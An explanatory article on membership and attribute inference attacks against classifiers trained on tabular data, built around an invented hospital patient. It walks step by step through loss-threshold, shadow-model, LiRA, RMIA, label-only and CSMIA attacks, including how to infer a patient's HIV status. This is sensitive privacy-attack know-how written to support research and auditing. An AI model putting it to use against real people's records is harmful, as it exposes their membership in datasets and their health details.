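# Membership Inference and Attribute Inference Attacks on Models Trained on Tabular Data

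## What does a classifier trained on a table give away, and to whom?

Membership inference and attribute inference are two attacks on the privacy of people whose records were used to train a machine-learning model. In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to learn whether a particular person's record was in the training data. In an attribute inference attack, the attacker knows part of a person's record and tries to infer a value they don't know, such as a diagnosis. Both attackers have some access to the trained model and some knowledge of the person, but they don't have the training data.

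Pêra, Carvalho and colleagues (2026) write in *SoK*, a survey that includes its own experiments, that tabular data is the predominant format in real-world applications. They name healthcare, finance, demographics and government statistics as fields that depend on it. But researchers have tested most membership attacks on images, or on tables with hundreds of possible labels that look little like the tables hospitals and banks use.

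### What a classifier learns from a table

Each row of a table is a record, usually of one person. Most columns hold features, the facts available about that person, and one column holds the label, the thing somebody wants to predict. The columns mix ages, codes, yes-or-no answers and missing values. According to *OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), this mixture is why neural networks, which are so successful on images and text, need carefully prepared data to work well on tables.

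A classifier is a rule that takes a record's features and returns one of a fixed set of labels. A training algorithm finds the rule by going through labeled records and adjusting the model so that its predictions match the labels more closely. The loss measures the mismatch. A common choice is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. A model that gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 has a loss of 0.05 on that record; at 0.60, the loss is 0.51.

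Most classifiers compute a probability for every possible label, and the probabilities add up to one. The probability for a label is its confidence score, and the classifier predicts the label with the highest score. A service that runs the model may show users all the scores or only the predicted label.

Five types of model come up again and again in work on tables.

Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the total to a probability between 0 and 1. A model with few features has few weights, so it can memorize little that is specific to any one person.

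A decision tree is a sequence of questions about the features, such as whether a patient is over 70 or lives in a particular postcode. The answers lead to an endpoint, or leaf, and the confidence score for a label is the share of training records in that leaf with that label. Unless someone limits its growth, a tree can keep splitting until a leaf holds only one person's record.

A random forest is a collection of such trees, often hundreds. Each tree is trained on a different random sample of the records, using random subsets of the features, and the forest averages the trees' scores. Averaging smooths out much of the quirkiness of any one tree.

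Boosted trees also combine many trees, but build them in sequence, with each new tree correcting errors left by earlier ones. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are the usual implementations. They handle missing values and categorical data, and Jiang and colleagues found them much faster to train than neural networks.

A neural network passes the features through layers of weighted sums, with a simple non-linear step after each layer. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss. There may be thousands or millions of weights, enough to capture subtle patterns and also store a good deal about individual records.

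No single type of model predicts best on most tables. Jiang and colleagues compared the best boosted-tree model, the best neural network and TabPFN on 1,815 datasets. TabPFN is a tabular foundation model, a pretrained network that uses labelled example rows to make predictions for a new table without retraining. Boosted trees came first on 31.6% of the datasets, neural networks on 33.9% and TabPFN on 34.5%. The models used standard settings, so careful tuning might shift these shares, and the comparison covered only tables small enough for TabPFN to handle. Because the results were so close, evidence about leaks from one type of model covers only part of what organisations are likely to use.

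### A hospital and its patients

Suppose a hospital trains a model on a table of 10,000 past patients to predict which patients will need to be readmitted. These four rows from the table are invented.

| Age | Postcode | Sex | HIV status | Readmitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | N7 | F | negative | no |
| 34 | N7 | F | negative | yes |
| 58 | N4 | M | positive | no |
| 91 | N4 | F | positive | yes |

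The last row belongs to a woman called Ruth. Readmission is the label and the other four columns are features. HIV status is the sensitive attribute, the value an attacker would most like to learn.

Age, postcode and sex are quasi-identifiers, which are facts that aren't secret but together can point to one person. *The re-identification risk of Canadians from longitudinal demographics* (2011) gives the example of the only 90-year-old woman in a postal code. A record is a single-out if no other record in the table has the same combination of quasi-identifiers. Ruth's record is a single-out, but the records of the two 34-year-old women from N7 are not, because they share the same combination.

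A few facts can be enough to make someone unique. Latanya Sweeney calculated in 2000 that five-digit ZIP code, gender and full date of birth were probably enough to single out 87% of the US population, according to the Data Privacy Lab's *Identifiability Project*. The share fell to 53% with town in place of ZIP code, and to 18% with county. Golle repeated the ZIP-code calculation on the 2000 census in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* and got 63%. Adding more columns raises the share. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019) used a statistical model of populations in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, and estimated that 15 demographic attributes would correctly re-identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset.

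Health tables can be less extreme, depending on what they record. *Fundamental privacy rights in a pandemic state* (2021) examined a table that a health authority released during the pandemic and found that 1,413 records (6.96%) had a unique combination of age, gender, place of infection and outcome. Adding the date of hospitalisation raised the share to 16.71%, even though that date was missing for 17,704 records.

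Being unique in a table identifies a person less reliably than being unique in the population. Ruth may be the only 91-year-old woman from N4 in the hospital's data, while three others live in N4 but have never been patients at the hospital. An attacker who found a matching row could not be sure it was hers.

### What the attacker knows and can reach

To find out whether Ruth is in the training table, an attacker needs her record, or most of it, perhaps from an old insurance claim. A successful attack would reveal that she was a patient at this hospital, which may not be sensitive. The harm depends on how the hospital chose the people in the table. If every row came from its HIV clinic, her membership would reveal an HIV diagnosis. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, make the same point about medical studies that compare people with and without a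 condition, where knowing which group someone was in can reveal whether they have it.

An attacker who wants to learn Ruth's HIV status starts with less information. A neighbour knows her age, postcode and sex, and may have noticed the ambulance coming back a second time, which leaves HIV status as the only column the neighbour doesn't know.

Either attacker also needs access to the model, and the hospital decides what kind. It might offer local doctors a web page that shows only a label, "likely" or "unlikely". The page might instead show a confidence score, such as 0.83 for readmission. Or the hospital might send a partner the model file itself, including all its weights or splits.

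An attacker who can only query the model and see its labels or scores has black-box access. Having the model file is white-box access, which includes everything black-box access offers because the attacker can run the model at will. Grey-box access covers a range of cases in between. For example, the attacker may know what type of model the hospital used without having its weights, or may have records from a similar hospital to practise on.

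The US standards agency, NIST (2025), considers black-box attacks the most practical because they need only the interface that ordinary users have. Its definition of a white-box attacker includes knowledge of the training data as well as the model. That definition suits attacks meant to make a model malfunction, but a membership attacker who had the training data would have nothing left to find out. For the attacks on Ruth, white-box access therefore has to mean knowing the model's structure and parameters but not the training data.

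### Why a model treats familiar rows differently

Training lowers a model's loss on the records in the table, but may not lower it as much on other records. Yeom and colleagues define the generalisation gap as the expected loss on new records minus the expected loss on the training records, averaged over the training sets that the model-builder might have drawn. A model with a large gap is overfitted. If the loss counts mistakes, the gap is training accuracy minus accuracy on new data. For example, a readmission model that classifies 97% of its training patients and 81% of new patients correctly has a gap of 16 percentage points.

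Ruth's row shows how the gap arises. Suppose the hospital uses a single decision tree and lets it grow until every leaf contains only one outcome. Ruth has an unusual combination of features, so she may end up alone in a leaf, and the tree then gives her readmission a confidence of 1.0. If none of the other elderly patients from N4 went back to hospital, a tree trained without Ruth can put them all in one leaf. It would then place Ruth in that leaf too and give her readmission a confidence of 0.

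Other models do this less crudely. Carlini, Chien and colleagues note in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) that neural networks easily reach perfect accuracy on their training data, and that the hard part is doing well on data they haven't seen. Model-builders therefore try to narrow the gap between accuracy on training data and accuracy on new data, for reasons unrelated to privacy. A narrower gap also helps with privacy, but it is an average over everyone in the table, so a model with a narrow gap can still behave unusually on Ruth's record. Yeom and colleagues proved that overfitting is enough to make membership inference possible, but isn't necessary for it.

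Differential privacy limits how much any one row can affect the trained model. It requires the training procedure to be almost equally likely to produce any given model whether or not any one person's record is included. The parameter ε sets how much these probabilities can differ, and so limits what anyone who sees the model can learn from it about each individual record.

### How to score an attack

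A membership attack usually gives each record a score and flags those above some threshold as members. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members it flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. Researchers summarize performance across all thresholds with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

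In a hypothetical test, the hospital runs two attacks on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. The narrow attack identifies 100 of the members with certainty and scores everyone else at random. The broad attack sorts people into a higher-scoring group of 550 members and 450 non-members and a lower-scoring group of everyone else. Scores within each group are random, and the attack identifies nobody with certainty.

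| | Non-members flagged | Members flagged, narrow attack | Members flagged, broad attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict threshold | 10 (FPR 1%) | 109 (TPR 10.9%) | 12 (TPR 1.2%) |
| Loose threshold | 450 (FPR 45%) | 505 (TPR 50.5%) | 550 (TPR 55%) |

Both attacks have an AUC of exactly 0.55, which is the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. In the narrow attack, a random member has a 10% chance of being one of the 100, who always score higher than non-members. The other members score higher half the time, so the AUC is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. The broad attack reaches 0.55 because every member is slightly more likely than not to score higher than a non-member. At the strict threshold, however, the narrow attack flags 119 people, of whom 109 are members, while the broad attack flags 22, of whom 12 are members, which is barely better than chance.

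Those last proportions hold only because half the people in the test are members. TPR and FPR do not depend on that share, which an attacker seldom knows. This is one reason Carlini and colleagues want researchers to report the TPR at a very low FPR, such as 0.1%. Another is that average accuracy can hide serious harm to a few people. They compare an attack that is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random about the rest with one that is right 50.05% of the time about anybody. Both have the same average accuracy, but the first does serious harm to a few people while the second is useless.

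Real attacks can fail in the same way. Carlini and colleagues ran a simple attack from Yeom and colleagues against an image classifier. The attack was right about membership 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time among the 1% of images it rated most likely to be members. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it found no members.

Pêra and colleagues warn against summarising an attack by its AUC, but they report most of their own results as AUCs. A strong attack on a random forest with a generalisation gap of 41% reached an AUC of only 0.507, while on another dataset a gap of 12.6% went with an AUC of nearly 0.60. The gap is therefore an unreliable guide to the AUC. The AUC of 0.507 also does not show that everyone in the first dataset was safe, because an attack that recognised 14 in every 1,000 members with certainty and guessed about all the others would score the same.

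## How does a membership inference attack work?

To measure an attack's TPR and FPR, a researcher has to decide which records serve as non-members and what the attacker can see. Most papers specify these choices by describing a game between a challenger, who trains a model, and an attacker, who guesses whether one record was in the training data.

### The membership game

1. The challenger draws a training table at random from some population and trains a model on it.
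2. The challenger flips a fair coin. On heads, they pick a record at random from the training table. On tails, they draw a fresh record from the population.
3. The challenger hands over the record, including its label, and gives the attacker access to the model.
4. The attacker answers "member" or "non-member".

The attacker also knows what the population looks like, and in the version that Carlini and colleagues use, can draw as many records from it as they like. An attacker targeting Ruth would have her complete row, including whether she was readmitted, and a supply of records from similar patients.

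Somebody who ignores the model and guesses will be right half the time. Yeom and colleagues define the membership advantage as twice the probability of a right answer, minus one, so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect attack scores 1. Because the coin is fair, the probability of a right answer is ½ × TPR + ½ × (1 − FPR). Doubling that and subtracting one leaves

advantage = TPR − FPR.

An attacker who calls everybody a member has a TPR and an FPR of 100%, and so an advantage of 0. In the hypothetical hospital test, the broad attack had a TPR of 55% and an FPR of 45% at the loose threshold, an advantage of 0.10. The narrow attack also has an advantage of 0.10 if the attacker flags only the 100 members they are sure of. Advantage therefore distinguishes these two attacks no better than AUC does.

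Papers differ on whether the fresh record in the coin flip may already be in the training table. Carlini and colleagues require it to be absent, while Yeom and colleagues allow it to be there by chance, because some records are more likely than others to appear in a random sample. If the challenger removed these accidental members, an attacker could do better by knowing which records are common, and the advantage would no longer measure only what the model leaks. Allowing them means that even a perfect attacker's advantage is less than 1, by the probability that a fresh record is already in the table. Yeom and colleagues expect that probability to be tiny in practice, but it may not be for a table with a few coarse columns, where many patients have identical rows.

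### Using the loss

The simplest attack asks the model about the record once and treats a low loss as a sign of membership.

Yeom and colleagues analysed a version in which the attacker answers partly at random. Suppose the loss is always at most B. The attacker calculates the loss on Ruth's record and says "non-member" with probability loss/B. With a loss of 0.2 and a B of 1, the attacker would say "non-member" one time in five.

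The advantage of this attacker is exactly the average generalisation gap divided by B. To see why, take the non-members first. The attacker says "non-member" about them with an average probability of (expected loss on new records)/B, so the FPR is one minus that. For members the average probability is (expected loss on training records)/B, and the TPR is one minus that. Subtracting the FPR from the TPR gives

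advantage = (expected loss on new records − expected loss on training records) / B.

If the loss counts mistakes, B is 1 and the attacker's guess involves no randomness. The attacker says "member" whenever the model predicts the right label. The readmission model predicted correctly for 97% of its training patients and 81% of new ones, so the TPR is 97%, the FPR is 81% and the advantage is 0.16. The attacker wins the game 58% of the time. Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, call this the gap attack and use it as a baseline for other attacks. An attacker would learn almost nothing about Ruth from it, because it wrongly flags 81 of every 100 non-members.

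The theorem gives the advantage of one simple attacker, and a more sophisticated one may do better. To prove that a model can leak membership without overfitting, Yeom and colleagues used a rigged training program. For each real record, the program uses secret keys to compute the features and labels of several decoys, which it adds to the training data. Anyone with the keys can compute Ruth's decoys and query the model on them. If she was in the table, the model should return all the planted labels. If she wasn't, and there are two possible labels, ten answers would all match the planted labels by chance about once in 1,000 tries. Yeom and colleagues trained image classifiers this way and found that accuracy barely fell.

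Carlini and colleagues found that normally trained image classifiers with identical gaps between training and test accuracy could differ a hundredfold in how many training-set members their attack identified.

In practice, attackers use a fixed cut-off instead of a random decision and flag every record whose loss falls below it as a member. Yeom and colleagues also described a more principled method for models that predict a number. An attacker who knows how the model's errors are distributed on members and on non-members can check which distribution makes the observed error more likely. The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) later used the same comparison with a separate pair of distributions for each record.

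### Shadow models

Attackers seldom know how the target model behaves on members because they don't know who the members are, but they can find out by training their own models. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) introduced these shadow models in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* and tested them on Google and Amazon cloud services that did not disclose the type of model they trained. Geneticists had already studied a very similar problem, in which they tried to determine whether a mixed pool of DNA included a particular person's, using only statistics about the pool.

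The attacker collects records that resemble the hospital's and trains several shadow models on different samples of them, using the same algorithm or the same cloud service as the hospital. They then query each shadow model with its own training records and an equal number of other records. This produces many confidence scores, which the attacker marks "in" for training records and "out" for the others. The attacker then trains an ordinary classifier, the attack model, to tell the two kinds apart. Shokri and colleagues trained a separate attack model for each label, because the scores depend heavily on the true label. To attack Ruth, the attacker queries the hospital's model with her record and feeds the scores to the attack model for her label.

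Shokri and colleagues used 10 shadow models for a table of hospital stays, 20 for shopping records and 60 for location data. Using more shadow models would have made the attack more accurate but required more computation.

An attacker can get records for training the shadow models in several ways. The attacker may have real data with some errors, which Shokri and colleagues simulated by flipping 10% or 20% of the yes-or-no features in genuine records. An attacker who knows only overall statistics, such as how many patients are over 70, can generate each column's values separately to match them. This loses any relationship between columns, but Shokri and colleagues found that it worked well.

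An attacker with no data can generate some by querying the target model. They start with a random record and repeatedly change a few features, keeping the changes only if the model's confidence in a chosen label does not fall. Records that the model labels with high confidence probably resemble the training data. On a table of shopping records with 100 labels, Shokri and colleagues reported 94% accuracy against a Google-trained model, and 90% when all the shadow data was synthetic. The search is harder when there are too many possible inputs to explore, as with high-resolution images.

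These attack models are little better than a loss threshold at confidently identifying members. Carlini and colleagues tried shadow training on a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, and the attack was right about as often as the loss threshold. At an FPR of 0.1%, it found 0.3% of members, while the loss threshold found none. The attack model had learned what members look like in general, and Ruth's record may not fit that pattern whether or not she is a member.

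### LiRA, step by step

LiRA, which Carlini and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses shadow models to find out how models behave on a particular record. The attack on Ruth works as follows.

1. Draw many random training sets from records like the hospital's.
2. Train two shadow models on each set, one with Ruth's row added and one without it.
3. Query every shadow model with Ruth's features and note p, the confidence it gives to her true label. Convert p to a score, log(p/(1−p)), using the natural logarithm.
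4. Fit one normal curve to the scores from models trained with Ruth and another to the scores from models trained without her.
5. Query the hospital's model, convert its confidence in the same way, and divide the height of the "with" curve at that score by the height of the "without" curve.

The result is a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observed score is if Ruth was in the training data than if she wasn't. The attacker flags her as a member if the ratio is above a chosen threshold.

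Step 3 converts the confidence scores because they bunch up near 1. Confidences of 0.95, 0.99 and 0.999 look almost the same, but they convert to 2.9, 4.6 and 6.9. Carlini and colleagues found that converted scores roughly follow a normal curve, unlike raw confidences and losses.

Fitting a curve also lets the attacker estimate how rare an extreme score is. Without the curve, they would have to count how many shadow models gave a score that high, and 256 models are too few to measure a rate of 1 in 1,000.

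Suppose the models trained with Ruth give scores with a mean of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Those trained without her have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0. The hospital's model gives her true label a confidence of 0.943, which converts to a score of 2.8. The height of a normal curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ at a score x is

exp(−(x − μ)² / 2σ²) / (σ√(2π)).

On the "with" curve, 2.8 is 0.4 standard deviations below the mean, and the height is 0.737. On the "without" curve, 2.8 is 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, and the height is 0.079. The ratio of the heights is 0.737/0.079, or about 9.3. In the membership game, the coin makes both cases equally likely beforehand, so the chance that Ruth is a member is about 90%. It would be lower if the attacker had initially thought her membership unlikely.

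By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test catches more members at a given FPR than one that sets a threshold on the true likelihood ratio. LiRA only approximates that ratio, because it uses one score instead of the whole model and assumes that the curves have the right shape far from the middle. In Ruth's case, a score of 6 would give a ratio of about 0.008, which is strong evidence against membership, even though such a confident prediction should, if anything, suggest membership. This happens because the "without" curve is wider and therefore higher at the extremes.

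### Judging each record against itself

An invented example compares Ruth with one of the 34-year-old women from N7. The woman from N7 is easy for models to predict because their training data includes many others like her, so adding her row changes little.

| | Ruth | 34-year-old patient |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained with her: mean, deviation | 3.0, 0.5 | 3.2, 0.6 |
| Models trained without her: mean, deviation | 1.0, 1.0 | 3.0, 0.6 |
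| Score from the hospital's model | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Likelihood ratio | 9.3 | 0.85 |

The hospital's model is equally confident about both women, with a loss of 0.059 on each, so an attacker who uses a single threshold must flag both as members or neither. Under LiRA, the same score is good evidence that Ruth is a member and very slight evidence that the other woman isn't.

Carlini and colleagues saw this pattern when they trained 1,024 image classifiers on random subsets of CIFAR-10. Some images had a low loss even in models that had never trained on them, and others had a fairly high loss even in models that had. The records with the very lowest losses are therefore mostly easy ones, whether or not they are members, which is why the loss threshold did worse than chance on the images it rated most likely to be members. It was much better at identifying non-members, and was correct for all of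 the 1% of images with the highest losses.

Carlini and colleagues started with that simple attack and added the parts of LiRA one at a time. The table shows the TPR on CIFAR-10 at an FPR of 0.1%.

| Attack | Using models trained with and without the record | Using only models trained without it |
|---|---|---|
| One loss threshold for all records | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| A separate threshold for each record | 1.7% | 1.3% |
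| And converted scores | 1.9% | 4.7% |
| And normal curves | 5.6% | 4.7% |
| And queries on altered copies | 8.4% | 7.1% |

Converting the scores without setting separate thresholds raised the TPR only to 0.1%, which is no better than chance. The last row of results depends on mirroring and shifting photographs, as the model-builder did during training. These changes have no obvious equivalent for a patient's record, so the earlier rows are a better guide to what the method adds on tabular data.

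*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) compared the methods on Purchase-100, a table of shopping data with 600 yes-or-no features and 100 labels, using one model query per record. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA found 4.5% of members, while a single threshold found 0.1%, which is no better than guessing.

### What LiRA costs, and shortcuts

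Training new models for every person would be slow, but an attacker with many targets can use the same models for all of them. The attacker pools the targets and trains, say, 256 models, each on a random half of the pool. Each person is then in the training data of about 128 models and absent from the rest.

This still requires the attacker to know the targets before training starts. The offline version of LiRA avoids that by training only models without the target and estimating how unlikely the observed score would be for a non-member. For Ruth, a non-member would score 2.8 or more about 3.6% of the time. Carlini and colleagues reported that using the offline version reduced the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% by at most a fifth. Jebreel and Sánchez found a much larger drop on Purchase-100, where their offline version caught 0.5% of members, compared with 4.5% for the full attack.

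With fewer than 64 shadow models, each person's standard deviation is hard to estimate, and Carlini and colleagues got better results by using a single value for everyone. In their tests, the attack worked almost as well when the attacker guessed the wrong neural network design, or trained the shadow models on entirely separate records from the same population. Using records from a different population reduced the TPR, which matters to someone attacking one hospital's model with data from another.

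The attacker also has to choose the threshold for the ratio without knowing who the members are. Many published tests avoid this problem by setting the threshold with the target model's own training data. Jebreel and Sánchez instead treated each shadow model in turn as the target and used the median of the thresholds that suited the others. On an image classifier trained to limit overfitting, they aimed for an FPR of 0.001% but got an average of 0.033%, and the rate varied widely between models.

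### RMIA

LiRA compares Ruth's score with her scores under other models. The robust membership inference attack (RMIA) also compares her with other people. Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023) introduced RMIA in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* because they wanted an attack that works with only one or two shadow models, which they call reference models.

The attacker divides the target model's confidence in Ruth's true label by the average confidence across the shadow models. With the curves in the LiRA example, that average is about 0.82, so her ratio is 0.943/0.82 = 1.15. The attacker then calculates the same ratio for many random people from the population. For the 34-year-old from N7, it would be just under 1. Ruth's membership score is the share of these people whose ratio is lower than hers, if necessary by a set margin. If this is true of 980 out of 1,000 people, her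 score is 0.98.

The shadow models still account for how hard Ruth is to predict. Comparing her with other people shows whether a rise of 15% is unusual for this target model, which might be more confident than the shadow models about everybody. The comparison also makes the threshold easier to choose, because with no extra margin, flagging only people who score above 0.99 should give an FPR of about 1%.

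Estimating an average takes far fewer shadow models than fitting a bell curve. With one shadow model on CIFAR-10, Zarifzadeh and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.69 for RMIA and 0.53 for offline LiRA. With 254 models, half of them trained on the target record, the full versions of both attacks had AUCs of almost the same value, about 0.72, but RMIA identified 3.2% of members with no false alarms, compared with 2.0% for LiRA. Zarifzadeh and colleagues also tested boosted trees, where RMIA's true positive rate with no false alarms was about ten times that of the other attacks.

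They conclude that RMIA is better at every budget. Jebreel and Sánchez disagree, citing later work in which LiRA found substantially more of the vulnerable records at an FPR of 0.1%. In their view, RMIA and other newer attacks do better than LiRA when the attacker has few shadow models, but not when it can train more than 128.

### When the model gives only a label

All of these attacks except the gap attack need confidence scores. If the hospital's web page shows only "likely" or "unlikely", the attacker can still learn something by changing Ruth's record slightly and seeing whether the answer changes.

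Choquette-Choo and colleagues use logistic regression to explain why the amount a record can change before its label flips can replace the missing confidence score. The model's decision boundary separates the records it labels "likely" from those it labels "unlikely", and its confidence rises steadily with a record's distance from that boundary. A record far from the boundary can also change a lot before its label flips. *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures* (2020) likewise found that members tend to lie further from the boundary than non-members.

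For tabular data, Choquette-Choo and colleagues made thousands of altered copies of a record, adding random noise to the numerical features and flipping each yes-or-no feature with a small probability. The record's score is the share of copies that the model still labels correctly. The attacker uses a shadow model to decide how much noise to add. A more precise method starts from a record that the model misclassifies and moves it along the model's decision boundary to find the point closest to the target.

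Against heavily overfitted models trained on a table of Texas hospital stays with 100 labels, the noise attack was right 80.3% of the time, compared with 73.9% for the gap attack and 84.0% for an attack that used the confidence scores. On a census table where the model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000, the noise attack took 10,000 queries per person and did no better than the gap attack, which needs one. The argument from logistic regression doesn't carry over to a single decision tree, because a tree gives everyone in a leaf the same confidence score, however close they are to the leaf's edge.

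*OSLO* (2024), which proposes a label-only attack, says that existing label-only attacks usually need many queries and struggle to identify many members with few false alarms (a high TPR at a low FPR).

### What researchers use now

The loss threshold and the attack models of 2016 now serve mainly as baselines and as sources of ideas for later attacks. LiRA was still the usual benchmark in 2026. Jebreel and Sánchez chose it for their study because they expected weaker attacks to do no better, and *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) also ranks it first when there are enough shadow models. *RecPS* (2025) uses the offline version, which needs less compute, to score privacy risk in recommender systems. *TabPATE* (2026) applies LiRA's method to tabular models that read their example rows at prediction time, including models that return only a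 label. RMIA is the main alternative for anyone who can train only a few models.

That limit should matter less for tables than for images. Carlini and colleagues' image classifiers took about six minutes each to train, so training 256 would take roughly a day on one machine. A logistic regression or a small set of trees trains much faster on 10,000 rows. An outsider attacking the hospital's model would probably have more trouble getting Ruth's full record and enough records of similar patients to train on. The hospital already has both, so it can run a stronger attack on its own model than most outsiders could.

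## How does an attribute inference attack work?

In an attribute inference attack, the neighbour who wants to learn Ruth's HIV status has the rest of her row, knows that the missing value must be "positive" or "negative", and can query the hospital's model. They complete the row both ways, send both versions to the model, and use its outputs to decide which version is correct.

The neighbour needs to know the label (whether the target was readmitted) because the main attacks compare the model's prediction with the actual outcome. *Can we estimate privacy vulnerability of individual records?* (Kabir, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual assumptions, which are that the attacker can see labels and confidence scores, knows all the target's other features, and knows which values the sensitive attribute can take. Most papers also assume that the target is in the training table, although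 an attacker can send the same queries about anybody.

### The warfarin study

The idea goes back to *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (Fredrikson, Lantz et al., 2014), a study of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The right dose can be ten times higher for one patient than for another. Too little can lead to a stroke, and too much to uncontrolled bleeding. Two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9, affect how much a patient needs, so researchers had built models that predict the dose from a patient's genes, age, height, weight, race and other medicines. They often published the models but kept the patient data private. Fredrikson and colleagues asked whether someone who had a model and knew a patient's dose could infer the patient's genes.

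They trained a linear regression, which predicts a number by adding up weighted features, on 2,644 patients and set aside another 853. The attacker knew the patient's actual dose, how common each value of each feature was, and how large the model's errors usually were. In one version the attacker also knew the patient's age, race, height and weight, and in another, every feature except the two genes. The attack has four steps.

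1. List every possible row that fits the known facts, including every possible version of the gene.
2. Run each row through the model to get a predicted dose.
3. Weight each row by how likely the model is to be wrong by the difference between that prediction and the real dose, and by how common the row's values are.
4. Add up the weights for each version of the gene and choose the version with the largest total.

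In symbols, the total for gene version g is

Σ π(y, f(x)) × p₁(x₁) × … × p_d(x_d),

where the sum runs over the rows x that contain g and fit the known facts. Here y is the real dose, f(x) is the predicted dose, π is the probability of y given that prediction, and each p is the frequency of one value. If the gene is the only unknown, the other frequencies are the same for every row and make no difference.

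In an example with invented numbers, a patient's real dose is 25 mg a week, and the model's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 mg.

| Version of VKORC1 | Frequency | Predicted dose | Relative likelihood of the error | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G/G | 0.35 | 42 mg | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| A/G | 0.36 | 33 mg | 0.73 | 0.26 |
| A/A | 0.29 | 23 mg | 0.98 | 0.28 |

The attacker chooses A/A, but its weight is only 45% of the total, so they should expect to be wrong more often than right.

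For VKORC1, always guessing the most common version was right for 36% of patients, while the attack was right for up to 58%. A model trained directly on the patient data to predict the gene was only about five percentage points more accurate than the attack. For CYP2C9, always guessing the most common version was right for 75% of patients, and neither the attack nor the directly trained model was more accurate than that.

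The VKORC1 attack was about three points more accurate on patients in the training data than on other patients, and Fredrikson and colleagues found a similar difference when they repeated the split 100 times. Most of the 22-point gain therefore also applied to patients outside the training data. That part came from the relationship between the gene and the dose, and only the small remainder came from information the model had stored about the patients it was trained on.

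*Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015) tried the 2014 method on a decision tree that predicted how happy people were in their marriages. The attacker wanted to know who had answered yes when a survey asked whether they had watched an X-rated film in the past year. The attack found only 1% of these people, and about 61% of those it flagged had answered no. About four in five people had answered no, so the frequencies pushed nearly every guess towards "no". An attack that used the record counts stored inside the tree did better, but a black-box attacker cannot see those counts. The 2014 method is now mainly of historical interest, as a baseline for later attacks.

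### CSMIA

In *Are Your Sensitive Attributes Private?*, Mehnaz, Dibbo and colleagues (2022) designed the confidence score-based model inversion attack (CSMIA), which does not use the frequencies. They reasoned that a model trained on Ruth's real row should do better on that row than on a copy with the wrong HIV status.

The attacker makes one copy of the row for each possible value of the sensitive attribute and queries the model with each copy. They record the predicted label and its confidence score, and compare each predicted label with the true label.

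- **Case 1:** Only one value produces the true label. The attacker chooses that value.
- **Case 2:** Several values produce the true label. The attacker chooses the one with the highest confidence score.
- **Case 3:** No value produces the true label. The attacker chooses the value with the lowest confidence score, because the model should be least sure of a wrong prediction when the rest of the row is right.

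If there are only two possible labels, all three rules choose the value that gives the true label the highest probability. With more labels, case 3 can choose a different value.

Here is the attack on two patients from the hospital's table, with invented scores. Both are HIV positive.

| | Ruth, 91 | Man, 58 |
|---|---|---|
| True label | readmitted | not readmitted |
| Prediction with "positive" | readmitted, 0.94 | not readmitted, 0.66 |
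| Prediction with "negative" | readmitted, 0.81 | not readmitted, 0.85 |
| Case | 2 | 2 |
| Attacker's guess | positive (right) | negative (wrong) |

Ruth would be in case 1 if the model had predicted "not readmitted" for only the negative copy. She would be in case 3 if it had predicted "not readmitted" for both copies, with a confidence of, say, 0.55 for the positive copy and 0.70 for the negative. The neighbour would guess "positive" in both cases.

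The guess about the man is wrong because, in this example, patients with HIV go back to hospital more often than other patients. The model has learned this pattern, so it is more confident that he stayed out of hospital if his status is given as negative. The same pattern makes the guess about Ruth right. Her scores might also reflect something the model memorized about her row, but the neighbour can't tell from two numbers whether they do.

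Ignoring the frequencies can produce many false positives when the value is rare. Suppose that 200 of the hospital's 10,000 patients have HIV and 2,000 were readmitted. An attacker whose guesses followed the pattern would label all 2,000 readmitted patients positive and be wrong about at least 1,800 of them. The 2014 attack would tend to make the opposite mistake and label nearly everyone negative.

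### What CSMIA found in real tables

Mehnaz and colleagues tested CSMIA on a census table of 35,222 people. The target model, a decision tree, predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, and the attacker tried to infer whether that person was married. CSMIA was correct for 70.3% of people, compared with 52.0% for guessing that everyone was single. Mehnaz and colleagues concluded that releasing the model would give an attacker a significant advantage.

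Their results for the two income groups suggest a simpler explanation.

| Income | People | Actually married | Labelled married by CSMIA | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 or less | 26,449 | 9,328 | 230 | 64.8% |
| More than $50,000 | 8,773 | 7,565 | 8,678 | 86.7% |

CSMIA labelled almost all the high earners married and almost everyone else single. An attacker who labelled every high earner married and everyone else single, without querying the model, would have been right about 70.1% of people. CSMIA got only 63 more people right out of 35,222. The model could still help an attacker who didn't know that high earners in this table were usually married, but it revealed very little about individuals beyond that. Mehnaz and colleagues also found that the attack worked equally well on people outside the training data, as expected if it relies on a general pattern.

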